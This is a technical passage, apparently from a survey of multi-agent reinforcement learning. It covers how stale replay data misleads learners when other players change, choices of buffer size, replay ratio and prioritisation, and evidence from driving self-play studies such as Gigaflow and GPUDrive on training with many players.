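Here x′ contains every player's next observation, and μₖ is player k's policy, which outputs a single action rather than a probability for each action. The next actions have to come from current policies because the value of the next state depends on how the players will act from there. Suppose an opening move gives no reward but leads to the situation in the example, where the learner takes the action that earns a reward of 1 against A. With γ = 0.9, the opening move is worth 0.09 against the current opponent. If the target used the other player's next actions from the buffer, the estimate would be 0.45.

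Lowe and colleagues therefore compute the next actions with slowly updated copies of all the players' current policies. A player without access to the others' policies can train its own models of them on the most recent samples. In a communication task, these models worked as well as the real policies, even though one was quite inaccurate.

MADDPG still uses old actions when it updates the actor. To improve player i's policy, it adjusts player i's action to raise the critic's estimate, but takes the other players' actions from the buffer. In the example, even a perfect critic would then give the risky action an average value of 0.5 and the safe one 0.3, so the actor would learn the wrong choice. *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the result as a best response to the mixture of actions in the buffer.

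In *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Iqbal and Sha (2018) update each actor using actions sampled from all agents' current policies instead of the replay buffer. This removes the stale actions, but *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that the players may then keep reacting to each other's latest moves, as in rock-paper-scissors. The buffer steadies learning because it mixes actions from older and newer policies, much as fictitious play has each player respond to the others' average past play. Either source of actions can also lead teammates to avoid an action that is rewarded only when both take it, as happened with QMIX.

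In a 2017 test of MADDPG, a "speaker" sees which of three landmarks is the target and sends messages to a "listener" that has to go there. MADDPG's listener reached the target 84% of the time, while the older methods all failed to learn the task. Fixing stale data cannot fully explain this difference, because some of the methods that failed were on-policy and had no replay buffer. Lowe and colleagues suggest that without a centralised critic the players get inconsistent feedback. For example, a speaker that sends the right message loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way.

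According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods, such as MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, often perform better. Centralised critics, however, are now common.

### Rewriting old messages

A message usually affects only what its receiver observes, not the physical state of the game, so a program can replace an old message after the fact. Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, do this in three steps:

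1. The program draws an old sample and finds what the speaker observed at the time.
2. It asks the speaker's current policy what message it would send now.
3. It puts the new message into the listener's sample in place of the old one and trains the listener on the result.

If speakers also listen to one another, the program starts a few steps earlier and rewrites the messages in order, so that each new message can depend on the ones before it.

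With five landmarks instead of three, ordinary MADDPG reliably reached only about four of them. Rewriting the messages let it reach all five more often, on average over 20 runs, and the attention-based method of Iqbal and Sha improved too. Adding the training iteration to MADDPG's critic as a fingerprint did not help. This suggests that fingerprints, which worked in StarCraft, may not help centralised critics, though this is only one task.

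The same trick doesn't work for most physical actions. If a car waited at the crossing and the program changed the recorded action to "go", the rest of the record would be false, because the cars would have crashed.

### Old positions carry wrong beliefs

In games with hidden information, a sample can mislead even if the program knows every action and uses current policies for the rest of the game. The best move depends on what the opponent is likely to be hiding, which depends on how the opponent has played so far. *NashDreamer* makes this point about its own method, which learns a model of a two-player zero-sum game and trains on imagined games.

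In a simple poker situation, the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. It always bets strong hands, but it used to bet 10% of weak ones and now bets 80%. After a bet, the learner can fold, which scores 0, or call, which wins 2 against a weak hand and loses 1 against a strong one.

| Opponent's policy | Chance of a strong hand after a bet | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 91% | −0.73 |
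| Current | 56% | 0.33 |

The learner should now call. But if the program draws old positions in which the opponent has just bet, the opponent holds a strong hand in 91% of them, so the learner will keep folding. Replaying the rest of the hand with current policies would not help, because the error comes from the choice of starting positions.

Importance weights can correct this too, but they must cover every move that led to the position. Here the opponent has made one move, so an old position with a strong hand gets a weight of 1/1, and one with a weak hand gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. These weights restore the correct chance of 56%. After ten moves by each of two opponents, the weight is a product of 20 ratios, as it is after one move by each of 20 players. According to *NashDreamer*, the variance of this correction grows with the length of the game and the age of the data.

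*NashDreamer* stores only complete games and always starts from the first move. It doesn't save the recurrent network's memory at each position, which would let it resume from the middle of a game, because the network keeps changing and its current version may no longer process the old numbers correctly.

Its experiments give some support to the argument about variance. They compared R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, with and without a buffer of 10,000 complete games. Replay helped throughout training in Leduc poker and in tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, and early in training in a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. In the two largest games, replay made the final policy more exploitable. The table gives the estimated total gain of opponents trained to beat each side; lower is better.

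| Game | R-NaD without replay | R-NaD with replay | R-NaD with imagined games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel with 13 cards | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Battleship on a 5×5 board | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

With ten runs per method, the harm from replay is about three standard errors in Goofspiel and two in Battleship. In Battleship, training diverged unless the program clipped the weights. The program replayed 26 stored games for every new one in Goofspiel and 40 in Battleship, so part of the harm may come from this heavy reuse.

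The imagined games avoid stale beliefs because current policies play them from the first move. Old data are still useful for learning the rules of the game, as long as the model receives both players' actions. In rock-paper-scissors, nine transitions are enough to learn the rules, one for each pair of moves. When the model received only one player's action in a variant of that game, its errors grew during training because its predictions had to account for both the rules and the opponent's changing behavior.

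### Storing policies and regenerating the data

*Policy replay* keeps old policies and throws away the data. Whenever the learner needs another dataset, the program plays new games with the stored policies. This is meant to cover a wide range of situations, as a replay buffer does, without keeping old evidence about how the other players behave in them.

In the method of Cui and colleagues, the program works backwards from the last step of the game. For each step it does the following:

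1. It starts new games and lets the stored policies play until they reach that step.
2. It has the other players choose their actions at that step with their current policies.
3. It estimates the value of each player's actions from the results, using the values it has already fixed for later steps.
4. It updates the players' policies for that step, and repeats the process with new games.

After the last step, the program adds the resulting policy to its collection if the policy visits enough unfamiliar situations. In the example with A and B, the stored policies would bring the players to the decision, where the other player would choose A 10% of the time. The samples would then average 0.1 without weighting.

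Working backwards also keeps the estimates for later states fixed while the program learns the step before them, which removes a source of change unrelated to the other players.

This method needs a lot of new play. For games small enough to store in a table, Cui and colleagues prove that about H⁶S²A/ε² episodes are enough to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms. That bound is HS times the one for V-learning, or 1,000 times as large in a game with 10 steps and 100 states. Unlike V-learning, though, the method gives the players ordinary policies.

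This may be practical with a fast simulator, especially if a pool of checkpoints is already kept for choosing opponents. It makes little sense for physical robots or slow simulators, where the main reason to use replay is to avoid collecting new data.

Cui and colleagues also assume that every player sees the full state. In the poker example, if the stored policies played up to the bet, they would again produce a strong hand 91% of the time. The learner would make the same mistake, even though every sample was new.

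## Choosing buffer size, reuse and priorities, or doing without a buffer

Anyone using replay must choose how much data the buffer holds, how often to reuse that data and which samples to draw. When other players are also learning, each of these choices affects how out of date the training data are. If simulation takes little compute, it may be best to train without a buffer.

### What a buffer costs in memory

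Suppose a game has 50 players, and each observes 200 numbers per step at four bytes per number. One joint transition takes 50 × 200 × 4 = 40,000 bytes, and a million of them take 40 GB. Storing every next observation separately doubles this to 80 GB. The program can avoid the doubling by storing whole games in order, since each next observation is then the following entry.

Storing the state of the game instead of what each player sees saves much more memory. If ten numbers describe each player, the state takes 2,000 bytes and a million states take 2 GB, but the program must recompute the observations whenever it draws a sample. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) do this in the driving simulator Gigaflow. They keep each batch only briefly, but the full observations would still take up too much memory.

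Memory is scarcer on a graphics processor (GPU). *JaxMARL* (2023) introduces a library that runs both the games and the training on the GPU. Its comparison of PPO with Q-learning leaves out Hanabi and the largest StarCraft-like battles because the Q-learning buffers were too big.

### Freshness against variety

A small buffer holds data that reflects the players' current behaviour, but its samples may come from a few similar games. Making the buffer larger adds variety but also keeps more out-of-date data.

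A sample's age is better measured in policy updates than in hours or game steps, because policies change only when the program updates them. The program keeps a count of updates, stores the current count with each new sample, and subtracts the stored count from the current one when it draws the sample. If the buffer holds C games and the program makes u updates per new game, the oldest sample is about Cu updates old, and a random one is about half that on average. With 5,000 games and one update per game, the average age is 2,500 updates. With four updates per game it is 10,000, so heavier reuse also makes the data staler. Keeping the average at 2,500 would then mean cutting the buffer to 1,250 games.

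A thousand small updates can change play less than ten large ones, so it helps to measure behaviour as well as count updates. The program can feed stored observations to the players' current policies and record the probability they give to the stored actions. If that probability is much lower for samples beyond a certain age than for fresh ones, that age is a sensible limit for the buffer.

Parallel environments ease the conflict, because a hundred simultaneous games provide varied data of the same age.

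There is little published evidence on the best buffer size. *Randomized Exploration in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a single centralised learner did better with a buffer that could hold half the transitions of a training run than with one that could hold them all. No other player was changing, so large buffers seem to hurt performance even without non-stationarity. Trying half and double the current size is probably more informative than copying a number from another game.

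### How many updates per game

The replay ratio is the number of updates per unit of new experience. Cooperative methods such as QMIX usually make one update per game, although a game contains dozens of steps. *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested two and four updates per game on six StarCraft tasks with VDN, QMIX and QPLEX.

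With more updates per game, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all won more often on average, after both one and two million steps. On some of the hardest tasks, VDN and QMIX almost never won with one update per game but reached good win rates with more. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because Xu and colleagues picked the better ratio of updates to games separately for each task. With four updates per game, QMIX learned faster on all six tasks but seemed to get stuck at a mediocre policy on two of them, and QPLEX improved on only two. On one task, VDN performed poorly with more than four updates per game.

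Part of the gain from extra updates per game may come from the original learning rates being too low. On one hard task, doubling VDN's learning rate worked as well as two updates per game and took no extra computation. Four updates per game still did better than either of the higher learning rates tested.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reset Replay*, went further with a method called MARR. Networks that train heavily on early data can lose their ability to learn from new data, which researchers call a loss of *plasticity*. MARR counters this by periodically moving every weight part of the way back to its initial value:

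$$\theta \leftarrow 0.8\,\theta + 0.2\,\theta_0$$

It also multiplies the observations in each sample by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so that the network rarely receives exactly the same input twice. Removing the resets lowered performance a lot, while the random scaling gave a smaller gain.

MARR made about six updates per game in StarCraft. Its replay ratio of 50 looks far higher than the ratios in the other study because it counts the updates after each round of play in eight parallel environments. Converting the other results to updates per game removes most of the apparent disagreement.

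| Method | Updates per round | Games per round | Updates per game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 2 or 4 | 1 | 2 or 4 | Much better than 1 |
| QMIX | 1 | 1 | 1 | Best of the ratios tested, which did not include 2 to 4 |
| QMIX | 10 | 1 | 10 | Failed to learn |
| QMIX | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | Best of the ratios tested |
| QMIX with MARR | 50 | 8 | 6.25 | Best of the ratios tested |
| QMIX with MARR | 100 | 8 | 12.5 | Worse than 6.25 |

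Yang and colleagues conclude that parallel environments allow a higher replay ratio. But when updates are counted per game, QMIX's best ratio was nearly the same with one environment as with eight. Counting this way also shows that their main comparison favours MARR, because the ordinary methods made only one update for every eight games. MARR still clearly outperformed them in a fairer test on two tasks, where each method used its own best ratio.

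MARR did not fix methods that were already failing. On the two hardest StarCraft tasks, only the strongest of the three underlying methods did well with it. In a predator–prey game, it helped MADDPG with three players but not with six or nine.

The two studies disagree about resets. Xu and colleagues found that resets made no significant difference at one or four updates per game and caused a collapse at 16. They think recurrent networks keep their plasticity without resets, since few units in theirs became inactive. They also appear to have used complete resets, which erase more of what the network has learned than MARR's partial resets do.

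Whether extra updates are worthwhile depends on how long a game takes to simulate. Suppose an update takes 0.1 seconds. If a game takes 10 seconds to simulate, going from one update to six increases the total time per game from 10.1 to 10.6 seconds, or 5%. If a game takes 0.01 seconds, the total rises from 0.11 to 0.61 seconds, and the same time could have produced more than five times as many new games with one update each.

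### When a surprising sample is only an old one

Prioritised replay draws samples more often if the network predicts them badly. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule. If δᵢ is the difference between the target and the network's estimate for sample i, the program draws that sample with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

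The small constant ε gives every sample a nonzero chance of being drawn, and α sets how strongly a sample's error affects that chance. With four samples whose errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the program draws the last one 25% of the time if α is 0, 47% if it is 0.5 and 70% if it is 1.

A large error can mean that the network has something to learn, but it can also mean that the other player has changed. In the earlier example, the action pays 1 only if the other player chooses A, which happened 90% of the time in the older half of the buffer and 10% in the newer half. If the network already has the right estimate for the current opponent, 0.1, its error is 0.9 on samples that paid 1, most of which are old, and 0.1 on the rest. With α at 1, old samples in which the other player chose A make up 81% of the draws, compared with 45% under uniform sampling. Prioritised replay would therefore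 make the estimate wrong faster than uniform sampling would.

Prioritised replay also oversamples payoffs whose errors are large only by chance. Even if every sample came from the current opponent, prioritised training with a squared-error loss would settle at an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0.1, because the rare payoffs of 1 have the larger errors. Multiplying each sample's loss by 1/(N P(i)), where N is the number of samples in the buffer, removes this bias. But it only restores the result of uniform sampling, which is 0.5 in the mixed buffer, so it does not correct for the age of the samples.

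The priorities also go out of date, since standard prioritised replay recalculates a sample's error only after drawing it. Lahire (2024), in *Samples Sharing and Prioritization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead draws a large batch uniformly, computes its errors with the current network, and then picks a small batch from it by priority. This did much better than independent learners in a pursuit game, but the results are preliminary and cover only one environment. Up-to-date errors would not fix the example above either, where the error is large because the network is current.

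A trainer can check for this problem by comparing the average age of drawn samples with the average age of the whole buffer. If the drawn samples are much older, an age limit or uniform sampling is safer.

### Filtering fresh samples

*Advantage filtering* applies the same idea to new data only, so a large error cannot come from behavior that an opponent abandoned long ago. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used it with PPO because most driving is uneventful. When a car follows a straight road, the value network usually predicts the outcome accurately, so the advantage is close to zero and the sample barely changes the policy.

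After each round of play, their program does the following:

1. It estimates the advantage of every action and finds the largest absolute value.
2. It updates a running average of that maximum, giving the new value a weight of 0.25.
3. It discards every sample whose absolute advantage is below 1% of the running average.
4. It trains on the rest, then discards those too.

For instance, if the running average is 50, the program drops samples with advantages between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the threshold is relative, it needs no retuning when the scale of the rewards changes.

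The filter removed about 80% of samples on average, and over 90% early in training. Throughput rose from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policies seemed more robust. The program still simulates every discarded step, so filtering is worthwhile when learning from a step takes more compute than simulating it. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, gained speed from a similar filter.

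### Sharing experience between learners

Players with separate networks can still learn from one another's data. In 2020, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SEAC, in which every player trains on the fresh experience of all players. When player i learns from player k's action, the program multiplies the loss by an importance weight:

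$$\frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid o_k)}$$

Most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the players' policies were similar but not identical, and the weights added little noise.

| Average return in tasks with rare rewards | Separate learners | One shared network | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey, three predators | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging, three players and four foods | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
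| Large warehouse, four robots | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

SEAC needed up to 70% fewer steps than the alternatives and added less than 3% to the running time of separate learners. Christianos and colleagues suggest sharing experience helps partly by keeping the players at a similar level. Without it, one warehouse robot may learn first and make all the deliveries, leaving the others with no rewards to learn from. Sharing had less effect with Q-learning.

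In SUPER, a method by Gerstgrasser and colleagues for sharing experience in Q-learning, each player has its own replay buffer and sends the others only the transitions with the largest errors, typically the top 10% of its recent ones. In a pursuit game, this raised the total reward from 181 to 454. Sharing all transitions or a small random selection gave no gain. The best results came from sharing between 1% and 10%.

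One possible reason sharing everything doesn't help is that, with eight players, seven of every eight new samples in a player's buffer would come from other players. If each player shares only 10% of its samples, that proportion falls to about 41%, and the shared samples are the ones most likely to be informative.

SUPER also improved results in two team games against frozen opponents, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues report similar results when the opponents were also learning. Priorities based on error can therefore be useful despite non-stationarity. SUPER did better than one shared network in the pursuit game, about as well in one team game and worse in the other. Both SUPER and SEAC assume that the players have the same kinds of observations and actions. A shared sample is also less useful if the same action would have a different result for the receiving player.

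### The case for having no buffer

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested MAPPO, their version of PPO with a centralised value network, on four sets of games. MAPPO usually matched or beat off-policy methods with a similar number of samples. For several years before this, researchers working on cooperative games had mostly used off-policy methods because they believed PPO needed far more data.

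| Game | Measure | MAPPO | Off-policy methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | Win rate | 93.8% | QMIX 39.1% |
| StarCraft, 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | Win rate | 88.3% | QMIX 9.4% |
| Football, three attackers against one defender | Success rate | 88.0% | QMIX 8.1%, CDS 76.6% |
| Hanabi, two players | Average score | 23.9 | SAD 23.9, VDN 23.8 |
| Hanabi, five players | Average score | 23.0 | SAD 22.1, VDN 21.3 |

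After equal amounts of training data, MAPPO did at least as well as the off-policy method RODE on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps, but it was far behind on some of the others. On one of those, it won 52% of games while RODE won 90%. With more data, MAPPO caught up on nearly every map.

QMIX might also have performed better with different settings. Yu and colleagues searched as widely over settings for QMIX as for MAPPO, but the settings they list do not include the number of updates per game, which later turned out to matter a good deal. The study is good evidence that PPO is a strong default, but weaker evidence of how much it outperforms well-tuned replay.

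PPO's speed is another reason to choose it. *JaxMARL* compared PPO with Q-learning on nine StarCraft-like tasks, five tasks in the cooking game Overcooked and two simpler cooperative tasks, with ten runs each. PPO scored clearly higher overall, and it ran 6 times faster on the StarCraft-like tasks and 10 times faster in Overcooked.

Q-learning can do without a buffer too. The PQN method runs many environments in parallel, trains on the batch they have just produced and then throws it away. It normalises the signals inside the network to keep learning stable, so it doesn't need the older copy of the weights that ordinary deep Q-learning uses for its targets. A batch from 1,000 parallel games is varied because the games are in different situations, whereas a replay buffer gets its variety from different times. Using only fresh data helps when all the players are learning, because every sample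 reflects the others' current behaviour.

Replay can still be useful when simulation is fast, however. *Parallel Q-Learning* (2023) describes a different method with a similar name, PQL, which is off-policy and collects data while its networks train. It learned faster than all the baselines on five of six simulated control tasks. Those tasks had a single learner, so changes in other agents' behaviour could not make old data misleading.

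More recent results in competitive games, from Rudolph and colleagues and from the two largest games in *NashDreamer*, also favour fresh data.

### Old data in language-model teams

Two experiments from 2026 tested old data in systems built on language models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, trained pairs of small language models to work together. The training data were pairs of attempts at a task, labelled with which attempt was better. The researchers compared three buffers with the same total amount of data:

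- The fixed buffer held the best 16 of 80 pairs, all collected before training.
- The growing buffer added the best 4 of 20 new pairs in each of four rounds.
- The decaying buffer was like the growing one, but reduced the weight of older rounds by a constant factor per round.

They tried each buffer with two training methods. MARLHF learns a reward model from the labels and then uses it to train the policies, while MADPO trains the policies directly on the labels.

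| Task | MARLHF: fixed | growing | decaying | MADPO: fixed | growing | decaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 70.9 | 76.0 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 92.9 |
| Programming | 46.4 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Calling software tools | 7.5 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Planning a trip | 63.6 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 46.8 | 43.2 | 41.5 |

The decaying buffer did best in seven of eight cases. The exception was MADPO training of two models working in parallel on trip planning, where the fixed buffer did best. This is weak evidence for keeping old data, because the models scored 66.2 before training and MADPO lowered their score with every buffer.

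The best decay factor depends on the training method. It was 0.8 for MARLHF and 0.2 for MADPO. After four rounds, the newest round carries about 34% of the weight with MARLHF and 80% with MADPO. Liu and colleagues tuned this factor, which gives the decaying buffer a small advantage in the comparison with the fixed buffer. New pairs also tend to show better teamwork, so the gain over the fixed buffer comes from quality as well as freshness.

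In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at whose games to learn from. They had the language model GLM-5.3 write and revise programs for competitive games, while its weights stayed fixed. The model studied recordings of either its own program's matches or matches between other programs.

| Game | Programs to beat | Final rank, own matches | Final rank, others' matches |
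|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| AntWar | 114 | 5 | 19 |
| Miracle | 253 | 26 | 15 |

In Miracle, tripling the budget for the model's own matches improved the rank only to 19, so the model seems to have learned ideas from other players' games that it did not get from more practice. The result was the opposite in AntWar, perhaps because the model needed to see its own program's mistakes. With three games, it is hard to say which result is typical. The opposing programs were also frozen, so the recordings did not go out of date, whereas they would if the opponents were learning.

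### Choosing the settings

| Situation | Reasonable starting point | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator, all players learning | PPO with many parallel environments and no buffer | If updates take most of the time, try advantage filtering |
| Slow simulator or physical robots | Off-policy learning with two to four updates per game | Age of the data in policy versions, and whether a higher learning rate does as well |
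| New data so costly that four updates per game are too few | About six updates per game with partial resets, as in MARR | Performance against the same method without resets, at its own best ratio |
| Buffer too large for memory | Store game states and recompute observations | Time spent recomputing |
| Prioritised replay | Correct for the sampling probabilities and limit the age of samples | Whether drawn samples are much older than the buffer's average |
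| Similar players with separate networks and rare rewards | SEAC for on-policy learning, or SUPER with 1–10% of transitions for Q-learning | Whether one shared network does just as well |
| Frozen opponents | A larger buffer | Whether teammates are still changing |
| Few, expensive labelled examples | Keep old examples but reduce their weight each round | Several rates of decay, since the best one depends on the training method |

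## Adding players in training and what has been measured

The trainer also has to choose how many players to put in each game. Published claims about "scaling to many agents" are hard to compare because they are based on different measurements.

| Claim | Usual measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation is fast | Agent-steps per second, where one agent-step is one decision by one player | Whether the players learn anything |
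| Each game yields more data | Agent-steps per step of the game | How far the samples repeat one another |
| Training still works in a large group | Returns or success rates after training | How much extra data and computation the large group used |
| The final players behave well | Collisions, wins or returns per player | Whether adding players made the task itself harder |

A simulator full of cars that crash at once can still set a record for agent-steps per second.

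### More players bring more data, but not in proportion

A shared network learns from all n players in a game, so a million steps give it 4 million agent-steps when n is 4 and 40 million when n is 40. If the 40-player run produces the better policy, it may simply be because it had ten times as much data.

The extra samples overlap, however. Forty drivers in a traffic jam all record the same jam. Suppose the samples from any two players in the same world have correlation c, and each has variance σ². The variance of their average is then

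$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)c\big)$$

so n players are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent samples. With c at 0.1, ten players are worth about five and a hundred are worth about nine. No number of players is ever worth more than ten. The table divides the same 1,000 agent-steps among worlds of different sizes.

| Players per world | Worlds | Equivalent independent samples, c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 |
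|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 909 | 990 |
| 10 | 100 | 526 | 917 |
| 50 | 20 | 169 | 671 |
| 100 | 10 | 92 | 503 |

The correlation is usually lower in a large world, since cars at opposite ends of a town hardly affect each other. Still, a trainer who only wants more data should normally add worlds before adding players. Crowded worlds are needed for some skills, such as merging in heavy traffic.

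A fair comparison between group sizes has to hold the amount of training constant, and the right way to do this depends on whether the players share a network. If they do, the trainer should fix total agent-steps (game steps multiplied by the number of players), which gives a four-player game ten times as many game steps as a forty-player game. With separate networks, that rule would leave each network in the larger game with a tenth of the data, so equal game steps are fairer. A third option is to fix total computation, which matters most when each decision takes more computation in a larger group, as when every player attends to all the others.

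The task should also stay the same as players are added. Doubling the number of cars doubles the traffic density unless the amount of road doubles too, so a drop in performance means something different in each case.

### Gigaflow: up to 150 road users in each world

The largest of the driving experiments is the 2025 Gigaflow run by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. Each world starts with 1 to 150 road users, with every number equally likely. The program runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight GPUs, so it simulates an average of about 2.9 million road users at once. A single policy controls them all, from pedestrians to large vehicles. The policy and a separate value network have three million parameters each.

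| Quantity | Full training run |
|---|---|
| Agent-steps | 1 trillion |
| Simulated driving time | 9,500 years |
| Distance | 1.6 billion km |
| Time on one eight-GPU machine | Under 10 days |
| Cost at public cloud prices | Under about $8,000 |

The run uses latest-copy self-play and PPO, with no pool of checkpoints and no replay buffer. Each round of play lasts 128 steps and yields roughly 370 million agent-steps, so the whole run has only about 2,700 rounds. Variety in the training data comes from running many worlds and giving drivers different rewards and vehicles.

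The program also makes some drivers erratic. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy doesn't train on data from these drivers, but the other drivers have to cope with them.

During training, each player observes only the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, and a set encoder combines these observations. Once a player has 20 neighbours in range, adding more players does not enlarge its input. Density also varies by map. The eight training maps have between 4 and 40 km of lanes, so 150 vehicles amount to one for every 27 metres of lane on the smallest map and one for every 267 metres on the largest.

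Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks, where it controlled one car and other programs controlled the traffic. CARLA uses long routes with staged hazards. nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes that start from recordings of real traffic. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 |
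| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

These are strong results for a policy that learned without any human driving data. The nuPlan and Waymax results are more impressive than the CARLA ones because their maps come from real cities where the policy had never driven, whereas it trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the Waymax score, which combines distance driven with the share of scenes free of collisions and off-road driving. They assumed full marks for distance when they scored the earlier methods, so the comparison does not favour Gigaflow.

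They also ran long simulations in which every car used the trained policy, and measured more than 3 million km between incidents. Each simulated world had 50 cars instead of 150. The cars drove with cautious settings, made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and the policy was given car dimensions slightly larger than the real ones. The result is evidence that copies of a careful policy drive safely together in moderate traffic, but it doesn't show how safety changes as traffic gets denser.

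The run does show how learning depends on total experience. In one diagnostic test, an obstruction forced several lanes of cars to merge. After 10 billion agent-steps, cars in the far lane still sometimes failed to get through, but after 100 billion they all did. Merging three streams of traffic without lights took the full trillion agent-steps. Someone who stopped training at 10 billion might have concluded that self-play could not handle dense traffic.

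Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested several design choices, including the varied rewards and the noise in the vehicles' movements, by removing them one at a time. They did not vary the number of players, so the run shows that training with up to 150 players can work, but not whether it works better than training with 20.

### The Tartu study: a similar recipe with much weaker results

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), of the University of Tartu in Estonia, followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, hoping eventually to drive a real car in Tartu. They trained two policies with PPO and self-play. One pools its observations as Gigaflow does and the other uses attention, but both fell well short.

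| | Gigaflow | Tartu, pooling | Tartu, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning players per world | 1–150 | Up to 32 | Up to 32 |
| What each player observes of the others | Nearest 20 within 200 m | Nearest 63 objects within 100 m | Nearest 63 objects within 100 m |
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Parameters | 6 million | 0.60 million | 0.64 million |
| Training map | Altered CARLA maps | Tartu | Tartu |
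| CARLA driving scores | 92–99 | 18–30 | 17–29 |
| Waymax score | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The details behind this table point to a difference in traffic rules rather than to 32 players being too few. A CARLA driving score falls with every traffic violation, and the attention policy lost much of its score that way. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations and estimate that 84% happened because CARLA applies a different rule from their simulator. CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red, whereas their simulator penalised a car only for touching a red line during training.

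In the other 16%, the policy drove the car around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the intersection.

Stop signs were a similar case. The training map did not distinguish them from yield signs, and there was no penalty for driving past either kind. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

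None of these failures is obviously connected to the number of players. The attention policy avoided other vehicles about as well as Gigaflow on the CARLA routes, with collision rates of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 on the three sets of routes against Gigaflow's 0.07, 0.00 and 0.08. It did worse on Waymax, colliding in 2.2% of scenes compared with Gigaflow's 0.43%. Some of those collisions happened because another vehicle appeared right in front of the car or inside it.

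Less experience probably explains part of the gap. Gigaflow had 15 times as much driving time as the pooling policy, but only about five times as many decisions, because a Gigaflow step lasts 0.3 seconds and a Tartu step 0.1. Experience cannot be the whole explanation, because the attention policy had an eleventh of the pooling policy's driving time and still completed more of its routes and collided less often. Sisask and colleagues found in preliminary runs that larger networks made little difference, although they still suggest longer training and larger models.

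Their training records suggest one benefit of larger groups. Each driver received a random penalty for collisions, and those with a penalty below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 had little incentive to avoid crashing. About 10% of drivers are this careless, so at least one appears in 19% of pairs, but they were involved in 49% of collisions. A world with 32 drivers contains at least one careless driver 97% of the time, compared with 19% for a world with two. Larger groups therefore give each learner more regular practice with unusual neighbours, though a trainer could get the same effect in a small world by making careless drivers more common.

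### GPUDrive: up to 64 players and different ways to count failures

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the simulator GPUDrive to train up to 64 cars at once in scenes from recorded traffic. All the cars shared a policy with only about 50,000 parameters. Each car had nine seconds to reach the real driver's final position, and lost reward for collisions and for leaving the road. They again used PPO against the latest copy of the policy, with no replay of old data.

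After a day of training on one GPU, the cars reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 scenes they had not trained on. On average, 0.44% of the cars in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. In their main measurement, Cornelisse and colleagues left out cars that started almost at their goals and had little to do. The remaining cars reached 99.4% of their goals, with 0.5% colliding and 0.6% leaving the road.

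In 896 of the 10,000 scenes, however, at least one car failed in some way. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them tends to widen as players are added. Suppose each player fails independently 1% of the time. A two-player scene then has a 2% chance of containing a failure, and a 64-player scene has a 47% chance, even though each player's failure rate is the same. Averaging by scene instead gives each crash less weight in larger scenes. One crash counts as 50% in a scene with two cars and 10% in a scene with ten. Comparisons between group sizes should report failures per player as well as per scene.

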